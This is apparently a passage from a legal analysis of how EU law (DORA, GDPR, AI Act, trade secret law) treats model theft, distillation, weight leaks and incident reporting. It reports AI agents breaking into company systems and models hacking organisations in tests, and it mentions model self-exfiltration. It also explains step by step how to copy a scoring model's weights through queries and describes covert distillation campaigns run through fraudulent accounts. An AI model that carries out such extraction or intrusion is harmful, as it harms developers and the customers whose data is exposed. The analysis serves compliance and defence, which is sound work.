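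A bank has a stronger reason to monitor staff than the employer in Bărbulescu v Romania did, because DORA requires it to look for leaks. It still has to choose how to monitor them. Blocking unapproved chatbots and recording the size and destination of transfers is much less intrusive than reading every prompt. The bank can limit itself to reading prompts when an alert gives it a specific reason, and it should explain this to staff beforehand. National employment law may add conditions, such as a works council's right to approve the system.

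Warning a suspected thief could defeat the purpose of an investigation. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager had good grounds to suspect serious theft. A bank with concrete evidence that an engineer is copying a model may therefore be able to monitor that engineer secretly for a short time. A general fear of leaks would not justify secretly monitoring everyone.

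The AI Act can apply to the monitoring software itself. Its high-risk list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which arguably covers a tool that scores how likely each employee is to steal data. From December 2027, a bank using such a tool would have to inform its staff, and the tool would have to meet Article 15.

### When a model supplier is an ICT third-party service provider

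Under DORA, a developer that sells a bank ongoing access to a hosted model is an ICT third-party service provider. The definition covers only services provided "on an ongoing basis", so a bank that downloads open weights once and runs them itself is not receiving an ICT service. If the bank pays the developer for support and regular updates, the developer probably becomes an ICT third-party service provider.

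The position is less clear when a bank uses a model through a cloud company. The cloud company is the bank's supplier, and the developer may be a subcontractor if it helps run the service. A developer that only licenses the weights to the cloud company arguably provides nothing to the bank on an ongoing basis. The bank should still find out which arrangement applies, since Business Quarter notes that firms must consider their dependence on the underlying developer even when they buy from another company.

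Supplying financial firms does not by itself make an AI developer "critical" under DORA. According to ESMA, the European Supervisory Authorities began selecting critical suppliers by collecting data from the registers in which financial firms list their contracts. FStech's *EU names 19 'critical' tech providers under DORA* reports that the 19 include the large cloud companies and the European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. The list still has no specialist AI developers, but some of the 19 sell access to AI models.

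The authorities have limited power over American suppliers. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated critical. But the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. Otherwise, it must work from the documents it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over cloud providers.

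Supervisors paid more attention to AI during 2026 but did not change this list. Their July statement on advanced AI imposes no new duties on suppliers, according to Goodwin, but developers can expect more detailed questions from banks. Pinsent Masons reports that the authorities have also begun asking some critical suppliers how they assess and reduce the risks of frontier AI. In October, the European Banking Authority issued guidelines on third-party risk. *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026) describes them as a way to deal with outages and suppliers that can no longer deliver, so they concern continuity more than secrecy.

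There is a good case for designating the main AI developers under DORA. European Central Bank research from November found that firms relying on the same few AI providers could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). The developers may not resist designation, since DORA allows a supplier to apply for it and Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime.

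### Model weights that cross a border

None of the three laws generally forbids a company to store model weights outside the EU. If the weights contain personal data, sending them to a separate company in a third country is a transfer under Chapter V of the GDPR. Moving them between two data centres of the same legal entity is not a transfer, because no other controller or processor receives them, but the company must still secure them against the risks in the new location. If a supplier hosts a bank's adapter, DORA also requires their contract to state the hosting location, whether or not the adapter contains personal data.

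Outside evaluators may need deep access to a model to test whether it is dangerous, but they rarely need to take the weights away. A developer can let them work on its own machines, which avoids creating another copy, and end their access when the test ends. If the evaluators are in a third country and the weights or logs contain personal data, remote access can still be a transfer under the GDPR.

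Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information confidential. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. Article 78 doesn't mention weights, but it names source code only as an example, and secret weights are plainly confidential business information.

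Article 78 is less certain to cover an evaluator hired by the developer itself. Testing a model to comply with the Act arguably counts as involvement in applying it, but the developer's contract with the evaluator should also require confidentiality, security and deletion.

A foreign government may also try to obtain weights by ordering a cloud company to hand them over. The United States can order providers within its jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Article 32 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where such access would conflict with EU or national law. If a French start-up keeps its weights in an American company's data centre in Paris, a US order for them could conflict with EU trade secret law.

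The cloud provider can comply if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, the foreign legal system must require orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and must let a court review the provider's objections and consider the interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum data necessary. It must tell the customer first, unless secrecy is needed for a law enforcement investigation.

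If the weights contain personal data, Article 48 of the GDPR applies a similar rule. A foreign court's order is not automatically enforceable in the EU, though the GDPR's other grounds for a transfer may still apply. The start-up therefore has some protection either way. If it moved the weights to a server in Virginia, it would lose the Data Act's protection, because Article 32 of that Act covers only data held in the EU.

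## Whether copying a model through its answers is theft

An AI company that sells access to a model deliberately sends out the model's answers. Model extraction uses those answers to obtain either the model's parameters or an imitation of its behaviour. Of the two, the company keeps only the parameters secret, which affects how each law applies.

### Recovering the parameters

The simplest case is a bank's scoring model that multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. With d inputs, the formula is:

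score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The x's are the facts, the w's are the weights, and b is a starting value. The d weights and b are unknown, and each exact score gives the customer one equation, so d + 1 queries determine the whole model if no score can be calculated from the others.

A model with 20 inputs therefore takes 21 queries to copy. A mortgage broker with an account on the bank's system could submit one invented applicant, then 20 more who each differ from the first in a different input. If raising the income by €1,000 lifts the score from 612.0 to 615.2, the weight on income is 3.2 points per €1,000. After the last query, the broker can score any applicant without the bank. If the bank instead sorts each of the 20 inputs into five bands, the model has 81 unknowns and takes 81 queries to copy.

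Rounding the scores to whole points makes this harder but does not prevent it. Each rounded score can be off by half a point, so the difference between two can be off by a whole point, which is a large error if the broker is trying to measure 3.2 points. If he raises the income by €50,000 instead of €1,000, he divides the same error by 50 and knows the weight to within 0.02. He can't do this with a yes-or-no input, such as whether the applicant owns a home, but he can compare many applicants and average the results. If owning a home is worth 12.4 points and he varies the applicants' other details, the difference will be 12 about 60% of the time and 13 the rest of the time, and the average gives him the weight.

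If the bank revealed only whether it would approve the loan, the broker would have to search for the income at which the decision changes, halving the range with each query. Twenty queries narrow a range of €100,000 to about ten cents.

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, too many to recover by solving a short list of equations, but researchers have obtained some of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports recovering one layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 with ordinary customer access. It estimates that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. These models are long out of date, and one layer is not enough to run a model, but the parameters were secret and the researchers got them without breaking into anything.

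### Training an imitation

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, on the original model's answers, without needing to solve for the original's weights. The student has its own weights and can have a different design.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the new model still takes computing power, but the developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

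The most useful text for a distiller is often the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which many companies hide or summarise. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. This also matters legally, because Anthropic sells the answers but withholds the full reasoning.

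### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

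Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

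The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

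The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of this discrepancy.

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic and the US agencies agree that it has legitimate uses. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain the progress, because Chinese developers have also published real innovations. Progress also depends on computing power. Moonshot expects the gap between its major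 releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion that a large open model might train on. But developers normally use such answers late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen text can considerably change a model's abilities, so the volume is weak evidence of how much the answers helped. There is much better evidence that large covert campaigns took place than that they account for most of China's progress.

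### Whether extraction is "model theft" under the AI Act

The EU AI Office's Code of Practice defines the exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Distillation does not fit this definition, because the weights stay where they are and the model writes each answer on request. Even someone who calculates a layer of the model from its answers has arguably not accessed the stored copy. The Code does not define "associated assets", which could include a model's hidden reasoning if the company stores it. But a distiller collects that reasoning as the model produces it, rather than from storage.

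Commitment 6 of the Code also covers "model theft", which neither the Code nor the Act defines. The Code's list of risk sources gives theft as an example of exfiltration, so the drafters probably meant stolen weights.

An argument that Article 55 of the Act covers extraction has to start from recital 115. In the European Commission's text, the recital lists "unauthorised access or model theft" after cyberattacks. If theft meant only breaking in and copying a file, "cyberattacks" and "unauthorised access" would already cover it. Researchers also apply the word to extraction. Carlini and colleagues call their own method a "model-stealing attack", although they obtained only answers from OpenAI's servers.

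A stronger argument comes from the purpose of Article 55, which is to protect the public from the most dangerous models. A model trained on a leading model's answers can learn to hack without learning to refuse criminals, and it can then endanger the public much as a stolen copy would. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A developer that encrypts its weights but lets anyone copy those capabilities through its interface has left much of the danger in place.

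The main obstacle to treating distillation as theft is the wording of Article 55. It requires "cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and distillation leaves both intact. Securing weights and servers, as the recital suggests, would not stop a paying customer from saving the answers. "Theft" is also an awkward word when the company sold each answer. If theft meant any use that the company's terms forbid, the company could reduce its own security duty by rewriting its terms. Plenty of distillation is also harmless, including, as far as anyone knows, the 5,000 answers in Shanghai.

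"Model theft" fairly clearly covers recovering secret parameters, but it doesn't cover ordinary distillation. A covert campaign to copy dangerous abilities is harder to classify, but the Commission wouldn't need to call it theft. It could rely on "unauthorised access", because the accounts were fraudulent, or on "circumvention of safety measures", which the recital also mentions, if the distillers tricked the model into revealing hidden reasoning. A provider of a model with systemic risk should therefore plan for such campaigns, even though the Code's detailed measures deal mainly with the weights.

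Distillation could also end a provider's obligations under Commitment 6, which exempts any model less capable than one that people can download. If a developer distils the best abilities of several closed models into one model and releases it for download, it might be more capable than one of the originals.

### Extraction under Article 15, DORA and the GDPR

The phrase "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15 of the AI Act probably covers more than the Code's definition, since the draft European standard explicitly includes model extraction. Article 15 would protect the bank's scoring model, which is high-risk, but not Claude as such. The distinction between parameters and behaviour hardly matters for a model as simple as the bank's, because an imitation that gives every applicant exactly the same score as the original has the same parameters, at least if the inputs can vary independently.

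DORA defines a cyber-attack partly by whether someone gains "unauthorised access" to an asset or makes "unauthorised use" of it. The mortgage broker has permission to submit applications, so each of his 21 queries may be authorised on its own. The bank can argue that it gave him an account to obtain scores for real customers, and that inventing applicants to copy the model is a different use. This argument is much stronger if the contract limits the account to real customers. The US agencies also link unauthorised access to breaches of companies' terms of use, but their advisory has no legal force in the EU.

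Article 10 of DORA requires the bank to detect unusual activity, whether or not the copying is called theft. Twenty-one applicants who differ in one fact each are unusual, but the bank can see this only by looking at their applications together.

The GDPR applies to extraction only if the answers reveal personal data. Training a student model to program using Claude's answers doesn't raise this issue, but obtaining a stranger's memorised phone number does. The clinic's nearest-neighbour model consists of its patients' records, so anyone who recovers the model also recovers personal data. A distiller who collects personal data becomes a controller of that data, with its own duties if the GDPR covers its activities.

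### What trade secret law adds

The Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, gives the owner of a secret a claim against whoever wrongfully took it. Under Article 2, the information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, and it must have commercial value because it is secret. The owner must also have taken "reasonable steps" to keep it secret. The Directive does not require anyone to take those steps, but an owner who does not take them has no claim.

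Weights that a company keeps on its own servers will normally qualify. It is less certain that the bank's scoring model would. If the bank gives exact scores to any broker who asks and never checks how many each one requests, a court might conclude that the weights were readily accessible. Limits on queries, rounded scores and contractual restrictions would strengthen the bank's case.

The bank cannot avoid disclosing some information about how its model works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated credit decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind it. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The bank can therefore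 protect its exact weights more easily than it can conceal which facts count against an applicant.

Article 3 of the Directive permits "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public or lawfully in someone's possession. Querying a model and studying its answers looks very much like testing it. But the person in possession must be free of any valid duty not to acquire the secret, and under recital 16 the parties can rule out reverse engineering by contract, within the limits of the law.

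Terms of use therefore matter. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms restrict this unless the company gives permission. It is less clear that a contract can take away the right to test a product that anyone can buy, because the Directive's condition about duties reads most naturally as applying only to products in someone's possession. A company that refuses to serve a whole country can at least argue that its model was never available to buyers there.

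A ban on using a model's answers also does not make them secret, because any customer can obtain them. A company that sues over distillation therefore has to identify something secret that the student model learned, and hidden reasoning is the best candidate. Without a secret, the company has a contract claim against the account holder, who may be a reseller using a false name. If it can identify a secret, it can also pursue a developer that knew, or should have known, that the reseller had obtained it unlawfully. EU courts can ban the sale of goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired secret. Such a ban would be useful against a rival outside the EU, but whether a downloadable model counts as "goods" is debatable.

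Anthropic's recent defences would help it show that it took reasonable steps. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, though that estimate can cover only the campaigns it knows about. 许 reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. A developer that noticed such traffic and kept accepting payment for it would have a much weaker case.

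### Monitoring customers to find distillers

A single query rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of honest customers might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To see that pattern, a company has to compare customers and keep enough of its logs to recognise a slow campaign.

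Anthropic analysed internet addresses, shared payment methods and data about requests. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Where the accounts belong to individuals, this kind of analysis is profiling, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour.

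The company also needs a legal basis for monitoring its honest customers. It could claim a legal obligation, but such an obligation should be clear and foreseeable, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not clearly require monitoring for distillation. A bank monitoring its own scoring model has a stronger claim because DORA expressly requires it to look for unusual activity. The company would also have difficulty relying on its contract with the customer, since it can answer the customer's prompts without comparing them with other people's.

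Legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, is usually the most suitable legal basis for monitoring customers to detect copying. The GDPR's recitals accept preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests, and fake accounts are a kind of fraud. Protecting a business from copying can also count, because the Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association, that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. The monitoring must be necessary, and the customers' interests must not outweigh the company's. The company must tell customers about the monitoring, and they can object, though the company can continue if it has compelling grounds.

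A company can satisfy these conditions more easily if it starts with usage data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Neither check requires reading prompts, which can contain information about health, religion or sexuality. Article 9 of the GDPR requires a further exception for processing such information, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The company should therefore read prompts only when the usage data gives it a reason, and even then Article 9 may prohibit it.

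Systems that detect copying will sometimes block honest customers. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract hidden reasoning wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to 许, and since 24 September the company has charged for the requests it blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with 10 million honest requests a day would block 10,000 of them. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Losing an account may not affect a hobbyist enough for the article to apply, but it could for a freelance programmer whose work depends on the account, so an employee should be able to review the ban.

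The US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the student learns less. This is harder to justify in the EU than an open refusal, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it and would have no reason to complain. The agencies' advice to share intelligence raises a similar problem, because one company's mistaken suspicion could lead every other provider to suspect the same customer. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing descriptions of attack patterns, and including names and payment details only when they have strong evidence against a particular account.

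## When a theft or leak must be reported, and to whom

A company may have only hours to tell a regulator after discovering that someone has copied its model or logs. Which regulator it must tell, and how soon, depends on whether the event counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, a major ICT-related incident under DORA or a personal data breach under the GDPR. A single intrusion can fall into all three categories, although a theft of model weights does not necessarily fall into any.

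### What triggers a report

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
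- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list theft. It does list serious harm to property, but copying a model probably doesn't qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats damage as serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose, and a company can still use a model that someone has copied.

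DORA's definition fits theft much better. Springlex's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms either its services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. Copying a file harms confidentiality even though the original stays in place.

Under DORA, a firm has to report only major incidents. According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an incident is major if it affected critical services and either involved malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data loss or reached at least two of the thresholds in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The thresholds include more than 10% of the clients who use the service (or more than 100,000 clients), a duration of over 24 hours, effects in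 at least two member states, and costs above €100,000. The rule, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, counts clients whom the incident "adversely impacted", so a client whose data a thief has copied counts even if the service never stopped.

A successful malicious break-in also counts as affecting critical services, whichever system the intruder reached, so a bank must report nearly any theft of weights by a hacker. The case is harder when an engineer copies a model she was authorised to open. The bank then has to check whether the model supports a critical or supervised service, and count how many thresholds the incident meets.

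Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A breach that affects a single record counts. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

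| Duty | Who reports | Threshold | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
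| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm | Major ICT-related incident | Financial supervisor | First notice 4 hours after classification and at most 24 hours after awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after that |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller | Breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Breach with a high risk to people | The people affected | Without undue delay |

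A developer that counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 has further deadlines for significant incidents. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

### Whether a model is "involved" in its own theft

In the EU AI Office's text, Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

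These deadlines apply if the "involvement" of the signatory's model "(directly or indirectly) led to" the event, or if the signatory reasonably suspects that it did. That wording fits cases where the model itself acts. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests, according to Tech Report's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Claude was clearly involved in those cyberattacks. But if a hacker copies weights from a storage server, the model is only the thing stolen and does not lead to the theft. Measure 9.2 also calls for a description of the model's outputs that led to the incident, and a file in storage produces no outputs.

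The glossary supports the opposite view, because its definition of exfiltration covers acts by an unauthorised actor as well as by the model itself. If a model had to contribute to its own theft, Measure 9.3 would cover an outside thief only when the thief used the model to steal it, and the drafters are unlikely to have put the word "self" in brackets to achieve that. A model can also be involved in an event by being the thing acted on, as a car is involved in a car theft.

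A company could also argue that it need not report a theft or leak that caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of those harms, and the Act's definitions prevail where the Code uses the same terms. The Commission's draft guidance weakens this argument because it says that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems. For general-purpose models, the guidance refers providers to Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains Measure 9.3, and to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

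On the better reading, a signatory to the Code must report the theft of its model weights within five days. A reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger this duty, so the signatory can't safely wait for proof that the thief has the whole file. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue with some force that the Act doesn't require it to report a theft until someone uses the stolen model to cause harm. By then the AI Office could do little except help deal with the damage.

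The Code requires an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. "Resolved" means the company has rectified the harm "if possible" and taken measures to assess and reduce the systemic risks. A company usually cannot recover stolen weights. It could reasonably close the case once it had fixed the weakness and assessed what the thief could do with the model, but an inspector might disagree while the copy is still in circulation.

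### The Commission's template and guidance

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes it as a way for providers of models with systemic risk to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The form's fields follow Commitment 9 and cover the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. Some fields will be hard to complete after a theft, since the company may not yet know of any victim, but the Code allows it to record that it lacks the information.

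The separate guidance on Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, appears to have still been a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission took comments on it until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus later that November, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. The draft is incomplete, with several lists of examples ending in an ellipsis and the passage on when a provider must contact a certification body breaking off after a colon.

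Reporting under Article 73 is less urgent now that the high-risk rules start later. The National Law Review describes the postponement as covering the obligations for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The more sensible reading is that this includes the reporting duty, because a duty to report on high-risk systems has little meaning before the rules that make a system high-risk apply. One could still argue that the duty already applies, because the copy of the Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for reporting, and Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements.

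### A bank loses its credit model and 200,000 queries

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a language model to assess loan applications. In March 2028, an intruder copies the model's weights and 200,000 logged queries from 40,000 customers, 8% of those who use the service. The bank discovers the theft in stages.

| Time | Event | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 02:00 | The intruder copies the files and an automatic alert goes off | Probably none, since nobody at the bank knows yet |
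| Tuesday, 08:00 | An analyst confirms that an intruder got in | DORA's 24-hour limit starts |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | The bank establishes that customers' queries are among the stolen files | The GDPR's 72 hours start |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | DORA's four-hour limit starts |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | The bank has sent its first DORA notice at 17:00 | DORA's four-hour limit ends |
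| Friday 10 March, 12:00 | The bank notifies the data protection authority | The GDPR's 72 hours end |
| Friday, 17:00 | The bank has sent its second DORA report at 16:00 | DORA's 72 hours, which ran from the first notice, end |
| Monday 10 April | The bank sends its final DORA report | DORA's one-month limit ends |

EU rules on counting time exclude the hour in which an event happens, so the bank may have slightly longer than the table shows, but it shouldn't plan on that. The GDPR's 72 hours include weekends. DORA lets some firms wait until the next working day, but banks cannot do so for the first two reports.

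The starting times are open to dispute. The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and the controller may investigate briefly first. The bank would argue that it became reasonably certain at noon. The authority might ask why nobody looked at the alert for six hours, particularly as banks are expected under DORA to handle alerts outside working hours.

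If the bank had delayed the classification, it would still have had to send the first notice by 08:00 on Wednesday. Article 5, as reproduced by Springlex, sets both limits, so the bank gains nothing by delaying. If it discovers only on Thursday that a seemingly minor incident is major, it has four hours from then to send the notice. Reporting too early carries little risk, because the EU's reporting template lets a firm later reclassify a major incident as non-major.

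The theft is almost certainly a major incident. The intruder gained malicious access, which also counts as affecting critical services. Malicious access that "may" lead to data loss is enough by itself, but a loss that harms the bank's business or its ability to meet legal requirements falls under a separate threshold, and the bank must then meet a second one. Read literally, the rules make the more serious event harder to classify as major. Here, the investigation and the letters to 40,000 customers would probably cost more than €100,000, which would meet a second threshold, so the theft would be major either way.

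The bank must also write to the customers, because the risk to them is probably high. Someone who knows that a customer earns €2,400 a month and asked last week about borrowing €15,000 can make a convincing fraudulent phone call. DORA also requires the bank to inform clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests, and one letter can meet both requirements. If the stolen log was properly encrypted and the key is safe, the bank can argue that customers face no real risk. It would then record the breach internally without notifying the data protection authority, but it would still have to report the incident to its financial supervisor.

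If an outside supplier had stored the log as the bank's processor, Article 33 would require the supplier to tell the bank without undue delay, though it sets no fixed number of hours. In the EDPB's view, the bank's 72 hours would start when the supplier told it. A supplier that has signed the Code might take five days to inform the AI Office. A bank should not have to wait that long, so its contract with the supplier should set a limit in hours.

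### If the intruder takes only the weights

If the intruder takes the model's weights but not the queries, the bank's reports under DORA hardly change, because the weights are also data and the intruder has still broken into the bank's systems. The bank would save the cost of notification letters, but if malicious access is enough to make the incident reportable, its costs don't need to reach the €100,000 threshold.

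The duty to report under the GDPR depends on whether the weights are personal data, which for this model depends on what it has memorised. A bank that has never tested the model for memorised personal data has at most three days to do so once it has reason to believe that personal data are at stake. It can notify the authority first and add the results later, because Article 33 allows information to be provided in phases. The EDPB has said that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, so a bank in doubt should report.

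The bank should test the stolen model for personal data before it writes to its 40,000 customers. It can't easily tell all of them that the file might contain something about some of them, and if it can't identify anyone at high risk, a warning would mostly cause alarm.

### How Article 73 treats a firm under DORA

The bank is the provider of its own credit assessor, so it falls under Article 73. But under Article 73(9), providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report a serious incident only if it infringes obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft accepts DORA as equivalent for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. It carelessly refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", but the intention is clear. If a fraudster later used the stolen weights to obtain loans, the bank would not have to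 report the losses under the AI Act.

A software company that sells the same credit assessor to banks gets no such relief and must report all four kinds of harm, because DORA's reporting duty binds financial firms and not their suppliers. Its customers, as deployers, must tell the company about serious incidents "immediately", which under the draft means within 24 hours.

The bank probably has nothing to report under Article 73, even under the part that remains, because the infringement must result from an incident or malfunctioning of the AI system. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as misclassification or downtime, and the credit assessor performed exactly as before while the intruder copied the files next to it. The leak of the queries could meet the other conditions. Data protection is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter, and the GDPR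 exists to protect it. The draft limits the duty to infringements that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale, and a leak of 40,000 people's finances could meet that test.

The answer changes if the intruder obtained the queries by tricking the assistant into revealing them, because the assistant's malfunction then caused the leak. If the bank learned this on Tuesday 7 March, it would have until 22 March to report, normally to its financial supervisor, which also acts as the market surveillance authority for such systems. If the leak harmed customers in several member states, it might count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days. Article 73 would also forbid the bank, as the system's provider, to alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation before it had told the authorities. If an engineer wiped the server on Tuesday afternoon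 to get the intruder out, the bank could be in breach.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded months earlier by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to break into Anthropic's internal business systems. The intrusion exposed personal data but no model weights. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's, gives the fullest account of what each company said.

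According to Cathedral's draft report, its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's systems through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers and says it kept its access to data to a minimum. It argued that if flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations, every American company should take this as a warning (Notimérica, *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic*, 2026).

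Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. These held some business contact details of customers and partners and basic user account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code or weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The company also said it cut off access the same day and had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It informed US federal officials. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

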